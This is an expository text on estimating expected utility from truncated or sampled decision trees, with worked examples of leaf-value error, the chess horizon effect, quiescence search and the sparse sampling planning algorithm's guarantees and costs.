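# Estimating expected utility from a small sample of possible futures

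## Decision trees, expected utility and the size of the future

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choice. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, give the orthodox rule that an agent under uncertainty should prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability, which is the average desirability of everything that might happen, weighted by probability. Following this rule exactly requires a complete list of possible futures, which hardly anyone has outside settings such as casino games. People, firms and computer programs therefore consider a few of the situations an action could lead to, weight them by how likely they are, and roughly estimate the value of whatever comes after. To see where such an estimate goes wrong, we need the full calculation it approximates.

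### Trees and their values

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order in which they occur, starting from the present. At a decision node, the agent chooses the branch. At a chance node, the branch is outside the agent's control, and each one has a probability. A terminal node ends a path with an outcome and its utility, a number for how good that outcome is by the agent's own standards. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, adds event nodes, where the agent has to supply its own probabilities, as a bettor does at a horse race, because nothing like a roulette wheel fixes them. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so this section uses "chance node" for both.

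The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Take an agent with two options. The safe option yields 5 for certain. The risky option yields 12 with probability 0.99 and −1000 with probability 0.01. Its expected utility is

0.99 × 12 + 0.01 × (−1000) = 11.88 − 10 = 1.88,

so the safe option is better, although the risky one turns out better 99 times in 100.

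In this theory, the utilities already express an agent's concern about the size of a possible loss, so the rule does not need to consider it separately from the average. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recounts the result of von Neumann and Morgenstern on which the rule rests. If an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, the agent chooses as though it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The zero point and unit of that function are arbitrary, and only the ratios between differences in utility are meaningful. The gap between 12 and 5 is 7, and the gap between 12 and −1000 is 1012, so the agent would be indifferent between the two options if the chance of disaster were 7/1012, or about 0.7%. It should take the risk at 0.5% and play safe at 1%, so a difference of half a percentage point in the probability of a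 rare event can reverse the decision.

When one choice leads to another, the agent values the tree by backward induction. It starts from the terminal nodes and works towards the present, using one rule at each kind of node:

- at a chance node, the value is the average of the values of the nodes that follow, weighted by their probabilities;
- at a decision node, the value is the highest of the values of the nodes that follow.

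Suppose the agent can also buy a test, at a cost of 1, that shows without error whether the risky option would end in disaster. The tree now has two layers of choice, and the agent evaluates the later one first. If the test is clear, the agent can take the risky option for 12 − 1 = 11 or the safe one for 5 − 1 = 4, so that node is worth 11. If the test shows disaster, the choice is between −1001 and 4, so that node is worth 4. A clear result has probability 0.99, so buying the test is worth 0.99 × 11 + 0.01 × 4 = 10.93. At the start, the agent compares 5 for the safe option, 1.88 for the risky option and 10.93 for the test, and buys the test. The gain comes entirely from choosing after the uncertainty is resolved, so an agent that ignored the later choice would count only the test's cost.

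### How fast the tree grows

That tree has seven terminal nodes, few enough to evaluate by hand. Suppose instead that the agent has *m* actions at every step, and that each action can lead to any of *b* successor states, the situations that can directly follow the present one. One step then gives *mb* branches. Each branch ends in a new decision with the same number of possibilities, so two steps give (*mb*)² paths and *d* steps give (*mb*)^*d*. *Integrating Planning and Execution in Stochastic Domains* (Dearden and Boutilier, 2013) gives the same growth for the work its planning algorithm must do, with on the order of *mb* operations for a tree one level deep, *m*²*b*² for two levels, and so on.

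Five actions with four successors each is a modest allowance for most real decisions. It gives these figures:

| Steps ahead | Paths | Time at a billion paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 0.003 seconds |
| 10 | 10 trillion | just under 3 hours |
| 15 | 3.3 × 10¹⁹ | about 1,000 years |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | about 3.3 billion years |

Faster machines help very little, because a computer a thousand times as fast gets only 2.3 steps further in the same time. If an agent made one such decision a week for ten years, the number of possible paths would have 677 digits.

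Two methods reduce this computation, but neither reduces it enough. One is to store the value of each state, so that an agent need not recalculate it when different paths lead to the same state, as they often do. The amount of computation then depends on the number of states instead of the number of paths. But the number of states can double with each yes-or-no fact used to describe the world. Dearden and Boutilier illustrate their method with a robot that fetches coffee in the rain. Six facts describe its world, including whether the robot is wet and whether it has the umbrella, so there are at most 64 states. With thirty facts, there could be over a billion states.

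The other remedy, which Dearden and Boutilier themselves propose, is to choose an action, carry it out, observe what happened, and plan again from there. The agent can then remove all the outcomes that did not occur from the tree, which saves a great deal of work on later decisions. It still has to choose its first action before it can remove any outcomes.

Even in chess, where the rules are simple and fully known, nobody can compute the correct value of nearly all positions. As Hammond notes, every chess position has a definite result under best play, and published databases contain it for every position with at most seven pieces on the board, but a game starts with thirty-two. Players and programs therefore look some moves ahead and estimate the rest. Because a correct value exists, it makes sense to ask how far off their estimates are.

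### Savage's two proverbs

The statistician Leonard Savage saw the difficulty when he laid the foundations of the modern theory in 1954. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972, revised edition) treats a chain of decisions as a single choice of policy. His example is a cook with five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. "Break it into the bowl" does not fully describe an act, because it leaves out what the cook will do if the egg is rotten. A full description is "break it into the bowl, and in case of disaster have toast", or the same plan with a restaurant instead of toast. Savage summed up this approach with the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it".

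He wrote that the first proverb, carried to its extreme, would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of life, in full detail, and choose one now. He called this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is far beyond human power, and added that nobody could plan even a picnic or a game of chess that way. The number of policies is huge even for a small tree. With three actions and four successors per action, a tree three steps deep has 1,728 paths but more than ten billion policies, because a policy has to specify a choice for every situation the agent might reach by following it. Backward induction avoids listing the policies, but it still has to work through the whole tree.

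Leonard Savage's answer was to apply "look before you leap" only within a "small world", a problem simplified until people can follow that advice. They then cross their bridges one at a time. In *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, his son, Sam Savage (2020), describes a small world as one in which you could list all the bridges you might meet, along with the chances of meeting them. Leonard Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and thought the choice might come down to judgment and experience.

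He also saw that simplifying a decision problem changes what the ends of the branches represent. Suppose a man called Jones has a thousand dollars and can buy a sedan, buy a convertible or keep the money. The simple analysis treats these as three certain outcomes, although the value of the convertible to Jones depends on whether he gets his holiday somewhere warm, and the value of the money depends on whether someone in the family falls ill. Each "outcome" in this small problem, as in any tree that has been cut short, is an uncertain future replaced by a single number.

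Later writers disagree about how much this limits the theory. Binmore holds that many economists have forgotten Savage's restriction. He interprets Savage's consistency as something an agent reaches by checking in advance what it would believe after every possible piece of news, which it cannot do in a large world. Sam Savage grants that it is naïve to model a large world as one models a small one, but thinks small models teach something true about large problems, much as a paper aeroplane teaches something about flight. Hammond warns against planning too little, because an agent that never considers a decision until it faces it will change abruptly from one model to the next. All three accept that the agent works with a reduced tree, but they disagree about how much to trust the results.

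### Drawing successors and listing them

An agent can reduce a tree by considering only some of each action's successors, and it can obtain them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

The agent can draw successor states at random if it has a simulator, a procedure that takes a state and an action and returns a random successor with the right frequency. It runs the simulator repeatedly and takes the plain average of the results. It doesn't need to know the probabilities, because likely successors turn up more often. Hammond describes chess programs that value a position this way, by the average score over many simulated games that start from it.

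Another method is to list a few successors, assign each a probability, and take the weighted average. In the example of the safe and the risky option, a list of two successors gives exactly 1.88, which a small number of random draws cannot do. But somebody has to know the probabilities and decide what goes on the list. Hammond's example is scenario planning, a business method in which planners work through a handful of futures in detail. They pick the futures that would matter most to the decision, even if others are more likely, so they would deliberately include the 1% disaster.

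A short list also leaves out some of the probability. If the agent lists only the good outcome of the risky option and multiplies its utility by 0.99, it gets 11.88 and implicitly values the other 1% at zero. If it instead rescales the listed probabilities to sum to one, it gets 12 and assumes that the unlisted outcomes have the same average utility as the listed ones.

Mixing the two procedures is worse. Suppose the agent draws 100 successors at random and gets the disaster once, which is the expected number. The plain average is then 1.88, the right answer. If the agent also weights each draw by its probability, it counts the probabilities twice and values the risky option at about 11.90. The loose phrase "sampling some futures and weighting them by probability" comes close to describing this mistake.

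### Three ways for a branch to be missing

Suppose an agent values the risky option at 12 and takes it because it has overlooked the branch worth −1000. This could have happened in three distinct ways, and we can't tell from the 12 which one it was.

A loss may lie beyond the horizon, the number of steps ahead that the agent examines. If it falls at step twelve and the search stops at step ten, the agent can examine every successor within reach and never find it. Whether the agent accounts for the loss then depends on the leaf value, its estimate of the value of a node where it cuts the tree. Errors in these estimates tend to be biased in one direction, and Dearden and Boutilier observe that search to a fixed depth tends to be greedy, choosing immediate reward at the expense of long-term gain. Repeating the search with the same leaf values produces the same mistake.

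The loss may instead have been a possible draw that did not come up in the sample. Ten random draws miss a 1% branch about 90% of the time, and the estimate is then 12. If the disaster turns up once in the ten, the estimate is −89.2. Both figures are far from 1.88, although the average over many such samples would be close to it. This error is due to chance, and more draws reduce it. If the agent was working from a list, the error depends on who drew up the list and why they left the branch off, and a second list by the same person may well repeat it.

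Or the agent may never have conceived of the loss, a condition that decision theorists call unawareness. Hammond takes his example from the *Odyssey*. Sailors who passed near the Sirens' island had in effect a tree with two branches: sail close and arrive early, or go round and arrive late. Their tree left out death on the island entirely, rather than giving it a low probability. The probabilities in the tree already summed to one, so nothing indicated that a branch was missing, and neither a longer horizon nor a larger sample would have added it. Odysseus did better because the sorceress Circe told him about the danger and about two actions that no earlier sailor had in his tree, stopping his crew's ears with wax and having himself tied to the mast. Unawareness can therefore make an option look too good or too bad. The sailors' tree overrated the direct route as they would have sailed it,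 while a tree that included the Sirens but not the wax would have underrated the same route.

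## Putting a value on the part of the tree that is cut off

An agent that looks ten steps ahead has to assign some value to everything that could happen from the eleventh step on. These values, called leaf values, often determine which action the agent chooses, because most of an action's consequences may come after the tenth step.

### Cutting the tree

Hammond defines the operation formally. The agent picks some non-terminal nodes and removes everything after them. Each cut node becomes the end of its path and gets a real number as its leaf value. This number should estimate the expected utility that backward induction would have produced for the removed part, had the agent been able to carry it out. If the cut falls on a decision node, the correct leaf value is therefore the expected utility when the agent chooses well from there on. The agent then applies backward induction to the shortened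 tree, using the utilities of any real outcomes that remain and the estimates at the cut nodes.

Dearden and Boutilier work through a small example in which each step of delay multiplies utility by a discount factor of 0.9. One action leads to state *t* with probability 0.8 and to state *u* with probability 0.2. The leaf values below *t* make the best next action there worth 2.1, so *t* is worth its immediate reward of 0.5 plus 0.9 × 2.1, or 2.39. The same calculation gives about 1.59 for *u*. The action is worth 0.8 × 2.39 + 0.2 × 1.59 = 2.23, and the agent rejects it because another action scores higher. The utilities in this comparison come entirely from the leaf values and the rewards collected on the way.

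Hammond shows that this procedure has the same justification as ordinary expected utility. He treats a leaf value as a kind of consequence, so a single utility function covers both real outcomes and estimates. The arguments for maximizing expected utility in a complete tree then also apply to a cut one, so an agent that accepts its leaf values needs no separate rule for trees that stop early.

The leaf values must be on the same scale as the utilities because the agent averages them. In a game without chance, a program only compares positions, so it can change its leaf values in any way that keeps their order. With averaging, such a change can reverse a decision. An even chance of leaves worth 0 and 10 averages 5, which beats a certain 4. If the agent used the square roots of these values, which are in the same order, the gamble would average about 1.6 and lose to a certain 2.

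The theory does not tell the agent how to choose its leaf values. Hammond says that full rationality would require the agent to justify them, along with its utilities and probabilities, and that his result does not supply that justification. An agent with absurd leaf values can satisfy every axiom. Hammond also considers trees that grow in ways the agent cannot predict, but the agent still needs a value for each place it cuts the tree.

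### Where the number comes from

The simplest leaf value is zero. If utility accumulates step by step, this assumes that nothing good or bad happens after the cut, which makes a short search greedy. At each step that it is dry, Dearden and Boutilier's coffee robot earns 0.2 if its user has no coffee and 1.0 if the user has coffee. To deliver coffee, it must leave the office, buy the coffee, come back and hand it over, which takes at least four actions. If the robot searches three steps ahead and puts zeros at the leaves, the search doesn't reach the higher reward. When it is raining and the robot has no umbrella, it stays in, because the search counts the risk of getting wet but not the benefit of delivering coffee.

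If utility belongs to whole outcomes instead, a zero at the cut has no fixed meaning, because the zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary. Adding 1000 to every utility in the example of the safe and risky options would change no decision in the full tree. But it would raise the disaster's utility from −1000 to 0, so an agent that assigned zero to a cut node would then treat the unexamined future as if it were the disaster.

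Dearden and Boutilier prefer to solve a simplified version of the problem and use its answers as leaf values. They keep the facts that matter most to the reward, together with any facts the robot needs to change those. For the robot, this leaves three facts out of six: whether the user has coffee, whether the robot has coffee, and whether it is in the office. The simplified problem has 8 states instead of 64. This assumes that the discarded facts, here the rain, the umbrella and being wet, make little difference. Being wet lowers the reward by 0.2 a step, so if the simplified problem uses the midpoint between the wet and dry rewards, it is wrong by 0.1 a step. Over an endless future with a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to an error of at most 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.

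Chess programmers traditionally wrote the evaluation by hand. The program counts the pieces on each side and adds smaller terms for features such as control of the centre. This assumes that the features visible now are a good guide to the result and are not about to change drastically. Claude Shannon, who first described how a computer might play chess, warned in 1950 that such evaluations apply only "in relatively quiescent positions" (quoted in *Neural Networks for Chess*, 2022).

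There was also some doubt about what these numbers estimated. *A Model of Two-Player Evaluation Functions* (Abramson and Korf, 1987) lists the words that textbooks used for them, including "worth", "merit", "strength" and "promise". Many researchers thought the numbers estimated the result under perfect play by both sides. But when a position is too large to search to the end, nobody can compute that result to check the estimate against it.

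Abramson (1987), in *The Expected-Outcome Model of Two-Player Games*, proposed a definition that a program can check. The value of a position is the average result if both players choose all their remaining moves at random. This average weights each ending's value by the probability that random play reaches it, which depends on how many alternatives there were at each move along the way. Suppose one move from a position leads to a single ending, a loss, and the only other move leads to two endings, both wins. Two-thirds of the endings are wins, but each first move has probability 1/2, so the position is worth 1/2.

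Players try to win, so it is odd to assume that they move at random. Abramson argues that the program has no information about what lies beyond the cut, and that without it random play is the only practical assumption. Assuming perfect play is also unrealistic, because it rules out escaping from a lost position through an opponent's mistake. Abramson and Korf add that even a random player should find it easier to win from a strong position than from a weak one.

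Valuing positions by their expected outcome has worked surprisingly well in games. In small versions of noughts and crosses and Othello, where the correct move is known, choosing by the exact expected outcome produced about a sixth as many errors as a standard evaluation in noughts and crosses and about a third as many in Othello. On the full Othello board, Abramson and Korf's program estimated this value from a random sample of endings and won 48 of 50 games against a program with a hand-made evaluation. The sampling program took up to an hour per move, while its opponent took at most two seconds. Neither program looked ahead, and Abramson and Korf warn that the opponent was not strong.

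Abramson also identified a case where the method fails. In a board-splitting game, a board is covered at random with two letters. The players take turns dividing the board and keeping one part, until a single square is left and its letter decides the winner. When the mix of letters gives both players a chance, some moves lead to forced wins and others to forced losses, but the average result below each move is almost the same. The method did badly in his preliminary experiments, and worse as the trees grew.

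When an agent has no opponent, valuing a leaf by random play never makes the value too high and usually makes it too low, because it replaces the best of the later choices with their average. The loss is greatest where later choices matter most. For example, the test from the previous section costs 1 and reveals whether the risky option would end in disaster. Suppose the agent cuts the tree just after the result and values both nodes by random play. A clear result is worth the average of 11 and 4, which is 7.5. A bad result is worth the average of −1001 and 4, which is −498.5. The estimated value of buying the test is then 0.99 × 7.5 + 0.01 × (−498.5) = 2.44, when the correct value is 10.93. The agent takes the safe 5 and never buys the test, because the leaf values are calculated as if it would choose the wrong option half the time. A less naive rule for the simulated choices reduces this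 bias.

A program can also learn its leaf values from examples. Abramson and Korf fitted the weights of a fast Othello evaluation function to estimates from their slow sampler. In a tournament of 400 games, the learned weights did as well as weights set by an expert. Using a learned value function means assuming that the situations at the leaves resemble those in the training data, and that later choices will resemble the choices made in that data. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the value functions game programs learn are often fairly crude, and that the programs make up for this by looking ahead during play.

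### How a leaf error reaches the root

Suppose no leaf value is wrong by more than *e*. An average of such values, weighted by probability, cannot be wrong by more than *e* either, and nor can the highest of them. Backward induction uses only these two operations, so it never magnifies the error. Each step back towards the present also multiplies it by the discount factor γ. With a cut at depth *H*,

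error at the root ≤ γ^*H* × *e*.

If every path reaches the cut and every leaf value is too high by *e*, the root value is too high by γ^*H* × *e*, where γ is the discount factor and *H* is the number of steps from the root to the cut. With a horizon of ten steps, the root's error is 35% of *e* when γ is 0.9 and 90% when γ is 0.99. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the root's error is *e* at any horizon. Looking further ahead then helps only if the leaf values at the new cut are more accurate or more paths reach a real outcome before it.

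Whether the error matters depends on how it is spread across the options. Suppose a firm is choosing between two vans and works out the next three years in detail, with a discount factor of 0.9. Van A is worth 10 over those years and van B is worth 8. What follows is really worth 20 for A and 25 for B, as seen from the end of the third year. Since 0.9³ is 0.729, the correct values are

A: 10 + 0.729 × 20 = 24.58

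B: 8 + 0.729 × 25 = 26.23

and the firm should buy B. If it overestimates both leaf values by 5, both totals rise by 3.65 and B is still ahead by the same margin. If it makes that mistake only about A, then A comes to 28.23 and the firm buys the wrong van. An error of 2.3 in A's leaf value would be enough. Putting zero at both leaves looks even-handed, but it underestimates A by 20 and B by 25, and it too leads the firm to buy A.

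An error cancels only if it affects every option with the same weight. If A were a three-year lease with nothing after it, its path would end in a real outcome, and a general overestimate of leaf values would raise only B's estimated utility. This happens whenever an agent compares a course of action that ends within its horizon with one that continues past it.

In the worst case, the errors raise the estimate for one option and lower it for the other. When both options are cut at the same depth, the agent can therefore trust its choice if their estimates differ by more than 2γ^*H* × *e*. Dearden and Boutilier use similar reasoning to reduce the amount of searching. In one example, the leaf values are known to be accurate to within 1. One action has scored 7, so it is worth at least 6. A rival scores at most 4, so it is worth at most 5, and the program can drop it without searching below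 it.

These limits apply to one decision, and small losses can add up if the agent uses the same faulty values every time. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) considers an agent that makes an endless series of decisions, looking one step ahead each time and using leaf values known to be consistently too high or consistently too low. If the upper and lower bounds on the true values are never more than ε apart, the agent's total loss is at most ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ), which is 11ε when γ is 0.9 and 101ε when it is 0.99. Looking further ahead gives the leaf values less weight but makes the agent rely more on its model of how actions lead to outcomes. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) treats errors in the leaf values and errors in the model as separate sources of loss.

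### The horizon effect

The calculations so far take the leaf errors as given. In a search, though, the agent's choices help determine which leaves it reaches, and some choices lead to leaves with larger errors. This caused serious problems in the chess programs of the early 1970s. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the problem the horizon effect and traced it to the interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search.

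Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, gives an example in which the program plays White and looks three moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately. White is bound to lose a bishop. If the bishop retreats, Black traps it by advancing a pawn, and the program finds this loss. The program then examines a pawn push that attacks a black knight. Black takes the pawn, and White retreats the bishop, which uses up the three moves. Black cannot win the bishop by a capture at that point, so the program counts it as saved, although Black can still trap it on the next move.

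On the usual scale, where a pawn counts 1 and a bishop 3, the plain retreat scores −3 and the pawn push scores −1. The true value of the pawn push is −4, because White loses the pawn and then the bishop. The leaf error is therefore 3 for the pawn push and zero for the retreat. Backward induction takes the highest value at each of White's decisions, so it picks the lines that delay the loss until after the cut. On the next turn the bishop is in danger again, and the program searches for something else to give up. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

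He also described a reverse form, in which a program takes a gain too early because it counts only gains that fall within the horizon. In one of his positions, White has a pawn close to promotion and could force it to become a queen with a slow manoeuvre that Black cannot stop. A program looking three moves ahead pushes the pawn at once, which lets Black give up a knight for it and makes the win much harder for White.

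Searching deeper only pushes the problem further down the tree, because there is a horizon at every depth, as *Giraffe* (2015) points out. One early remedy was to search two moves further along any line that had just become the favourite. In Berliner's example, this shows that the pawn push is useless, but it would miss a threat that takes two moves to carry out.

The standard remedy is quiescence search. If the position at the depth limit is not quiet, meaning that a capture or similar threat is about to change its value, the program keeps searching until it reaches one that is. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) gives the simplest case, a line that wins a pawn on the last move examined and loses a rook on the next, where searching one more move is enough to correct the value. *Searching to Variable Depth in Computer Chess* (Kaindl, 1983) proposes varying the depth of the main search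 as well.

Quiescence search depends on knowing which moves can upset a position. To keep the extra search short, programs usually include only a few kinds of move, and *Giraffe* warns that including too few leaves milder forms of the horizon effect. Berliner's trapped bishop is an example, because the program's quiescence search considered captures but the bishop was trapped by a quiet pawn advance. Berliner concluded that the program must search until every feature its evaluation counts has settled, not just the number of pieces. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), getting quiescence search to work still takes much experimentation.

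The same idea applies outside games. A firm that ends its forecast a month before a large loan falls due has stopped at an unsettled point. It should either extend the forecast past the repayment or subtract the debt from the leaf value. This is easy with a loan because the contract gives the repayment date. It is harder with a van whose engine is wearing out, because at the end of the third year it may look just like a van that will run for another ten years.

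## Sampling successor states at random

The errors in the last section came from leaf values. Drawing successors at random adds sampling error, because a different set of draws would have given a different average. This error is easier to control, since the agent can make it as small as it likes by drawing more successors, but that takes many draws when there are several decisions in a row.

### One chance node

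Suppose an agent draws *n* successors of one action from a simulator, knows the value of each, and takes the plain average. This estimate is unbiased for every *n*, meaning that its expected value equals the correct value, although an estimate from a single draw may be far from it.

The error of a sample average depends on how spread out the outcomes are. Spread is usually measured by the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. For the risky option from the first section, which yields 12 or −1000, the standard deviation is 1012 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 100.7. The average of *n* independent draws has a standard deviation √*n* times smaller, so it is about 10 for 100 draws and about 1 for 10,000. To halve the error, the agent needs four times as many draws.

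Suppose the agent wants to be 95% confident that its estimate is within 1 of the correct value. The average of a large sample roughly follows the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The agent therefore needs 1.96 × 100.7/√*n* to be 1, which gives about 39,000 draws. A sample of that size contains the disaster about 390 times, enough for the normal approximation to be good.

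This calculation uses the standard deviation, which the agent usually doesn't know. It can estimate it from the draws, but a sample that happens to miss the disaster consists entirely of 12s, and its estimated standard deviation is zero. Hoeffding's inequality needs only the range of possible values. RL Theory's *online planning*, a set of lecture notes, states it for values between 0 and 1. For values that span a range *w*, it becomes the following: with probability at least 1 − ζ, the average of *n* independent draws differs from the correct value by at most

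*w* × √(ln(2/ζ)/2*n*).

With *w* = 1012 and ζ = 0.05, the agent needs about 1.9 million draws to bring this down to 1.

That is 48 times as many as before, mostly because the inequality has to hold for every distribution with the same range. In the worst case, half the probability lies at each end of the range, which gives a standard deviation of 506, about five times the real one. The number of draws needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this accounts for a factor of 25. The remaining factor of about 2 arises because the guarantee has to hold for samples of any size. An agent can use the smaller number if it knows that the disaster is rare, but not if it knows only the best and worst outcomes.

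Neither calculation involves the number of possible successors. If the risky option could end in a million different disasters, each worth −1000, with a total probability of 1%, the agent would need the same number of draws.

### From one node to a tree

If the agent had no further decisions to make, the same method would work for a future of any length. The agent would run rollouts to the end, add up the utility along each, and average the totals, counting each rollout as one draw.

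Later decisions make this harder, because a successor's value depends on what the agent would do there. To work that out, the agent has to compare the available actions by averaging over the successors of each, where it will have to choose again. A rollout that picks actions by a simple rule gives the value of following that rule, which can be far too low, as with random play in the last section.

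Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, deal with this by nesting the averages. A Markov decision process is a problem in which each step pays a reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. The agent wants the highest expected total of discounted rewards. To estimate the value of a state with *h* steps to go, their algorithm does the following:

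1. If *h* is zero, return zero.
2. For each action, call the simulator *C* times and keep the *C* successors.
3. Estimate the value of each successor by this same procedure, with *h* − 1 steps to go.
4. For each action, add its immediate reward to the discount factor times the plain average of its successors' values.
5. Return the highest of these results.

The agent applies this to its current state with *h* equal to the horizon *H* and takes the action with the highest result. It then builds a new tree from the state it reaches.

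An example with two actions and *C* = 3 is a workshop with one machine, which is sound, worn or broken. Each month the owner either runs the machine or services it. Running it earns 1 and servicing it earns 0.5, but both earn nothing if it is broken. Servicing always makes the machine sound. Running a sound machine may make it worn, and running a worn one breaks it half the time. The machine is now worn, the discount factor is 0.9, and the owner looks three months ahead.

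The owner draws three successors for each action, which makes 6. Each of these needs 6 of its own, which makes 36, and each of those needs another 6, which makes 216. The 216 leaves get the value zero. With one month to go, a working machine is therefore worth 1 and a broken one is worth nothing. With two months to go, the six successors of the first month come out as follows:

| First action | Successor drawn | Estimate for running next | Estimate for servicing next | Value |
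|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | worn | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Run | broken | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run | worn | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Service | sound | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Service | sound | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Service | sound | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The two worn machines are in the same state, but the draws below them differ. Running the machine led to a breakdown in two of the three draws in the first row and one of the three in the third. The estimate for running the machine now is 1 + 0.9 × (1.4 + 0.9 + 1.6)/3 = 2.17, and the estimate for servicing it is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 2.21, so the owner services it.

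This is the right decision, since the exact three-month values are 2.06 and 2.21, but it depended on luck. With one fewer breakdown in the first row, the estimate for running would have been 2.23, and running would have been chosen. Such errors occur partly because three draws are too few and partly because the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average, which a later section discusses.

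### The guarantee

Kearns and colleagues prove that some number of draws is always enough. Let *m* be the number of actions, *R* the largest possible reward in absolute value and γ the discount factor. Let ε be the loss the agent will tolerate, which is the gap between the expected total reward of the best policy and that of an agent that uses sparse sampling at every step for ever. Set

*V* = *R*/(1 − γ)

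λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4

*H* = ln(*V*/λ)/ln(1/γ), rounded up

*C* = (*V*²/λ²) × [2*H* ln(*mHV*²/λ²) + ln(*R*/λ)].

Their Theorem 1 states that the loss is then at most ε from every starting state, and that each decision takes on the order of (*mC*)^*H* simulator calls. *V* is the largest total the agent could collect, and λ is the error it allows in a single average.

The proof follows the errors from the leaves to the root. To keep the constants simple, take rewards between 0 and *R*. An action's estimate can be wrong because the *C* successors are an unrepresentative sample, and also because the values of those successors are themselves estimates. Suppose the sampling error is at most λ and the error inherited from the successors is at most α. The agent multiplies the average by γ, so the action's estimate is wrong by at most γ(λ + α). This becomes the inherited error one level nearer the root.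 At the leaves, where the agent puts zeros, the error is at most *V*. After *H* levels, the total is at most

γλ + γ²λ + … + γ^*H* λ + γ^*H* *V*.

The formula for *H* keeps the last term no larger than λ, so the whole sum is at most λ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this bound is ten times the error allowed in a single average, regardless of the tree's depth.

All this assumes that no average in the tree misses by more than λ. For a single average, the chance of a miss is at most *e*^(−λ²*C*/*V*²), by a Hoeffding-type bound. The tree contains on the order of (*mC*)^*H* averages, and the chance that at least one misses is at most the sum of their individual chances. As *C* increases, the number of averages grows only as a power of *C*, while the chance that each one misses falls exponentially, so a large enough *C* makes the total chance as small as the agent wants. The formula above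 brings it down to λ/*R*.

The last step is to bound the loss that errors in the estimates can cause. The agent may overrate the action it takes by up to λ/(1 − γ) and underrate the best action by as much, so it can lose up to 2λ/(1 − γ) at a single decision. If it loses that much at every step, the discounted total is 2λ/(1 − γ)², which is ε/2. Decisions where a sample average is off by more than the allowed error are rare, and they add at most another ε/2.

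This argument does not depend on the number of states. Kearns and colleagues point out that a small sample may represent an action's possible next states very poorly and still give a good estimate of their average value. Suppose an action leads to any of a million equally likely states, with values between 0 and 10. A thousand random draws cover at most 0.1% of the states, but by the normal approximation, the average value of the draws is within about 0.3 of the true average 95% of the time.

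RL Theory explains that the agent needs accurate averages only at the states in its own tree. If it needed them at every state in the problem, *C* would have to grow with the logarithm of the number of states. But the states in the tree are themselves random, and adding up the chances of failure is not valid for a set of states picked by the same draws that might fail. The argument still works because the draws at each new state are independent of the draws that led there.

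### What the guarantee assumes

The simulator must be correct. If it is wrong, drawing more samples only brings the estimates closer to the wrong values. The agent must also be able to start the simulator from any state, as many times as it needs. Real experience doesn't allow this, because the agent can't go back to an earlier moment and try a different action.

Rewards must have a known limit, because both *H* and *C* depend on it. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the tolerated loss is 1. If the largest reward or loss in one step rises from 1 to 1,000, *H* rises from 79 to 145 and the factor *V*²/λ² in *C* becomes a million times as large. If the loss in one step has no limit, the theorem gives no value for *C*.

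Discounting makes it safe to ignore what happens after the horizon. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99, with rewards still at most 1, increases *H* from 79 to 1,513. Kearns and colleagues say the result also holds without discounting if the problem ends after a fixed number of steps.

### What it costs

The figure of 79 steps comes from an easy case with two actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerated loss of 1 out of a possible total of 10. Here *V* is 10 and λ is 0.0025, so the formulas give *H* = 79 and *C* ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁰. A single decision could then take around 10⁸⁷² simulator calls. The theorem shows that an agent can plan in a world with infinitely many states, but its bound on the number of calls is far too large to be a practical guide.

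In a problem with a finite number of states, valuing all of them can take far fewer draws than sparse sampling. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, show that an agent can do this with on the order of *N* ln(*N*/ζ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) draws, where *N* is the number of state-action pairs, ε is now the error in the values and ζ is the chance of failure. They also prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For a world of a billion states, with two actions and values accurate enough to keep the loss below 1, the formula gives roughly 10¹⁶ draws, up to that constant, which is far fewer than 10⁸⁷². *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that sparse sampling is practical only for short horizons or moderate discount factors.

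Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the computation, including drawing fewer successors deeper in the tree, where discounting reduces the effect of errors on the root. If the agent draws γ^(2*i*) × *C* successors per action at depth *i*, they report, the errors grow little and the running time falls to its square root. In the example, the number of draws per action would fall from 55 billion at the root to about 4,000 at the last level. The total would still be about 10⁵⁹⁰ calls. This is more than the square root of the original total because the square-root estimate leaves out logarithmic factors, which are large in this example.

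Another way to reduce the number of calls is to use more accurate leaf values. If the agent's leaf values are accurate to within 1, instead of zeros that could be wrong by 10, the same reasoning reduces *H* from 79 to 57 and the number of calls to about 10⁶²¹. The agent can also merge nodes that represent the same state, which in the workshop would leave at most three nodes at each level, however many successors the owner drew.

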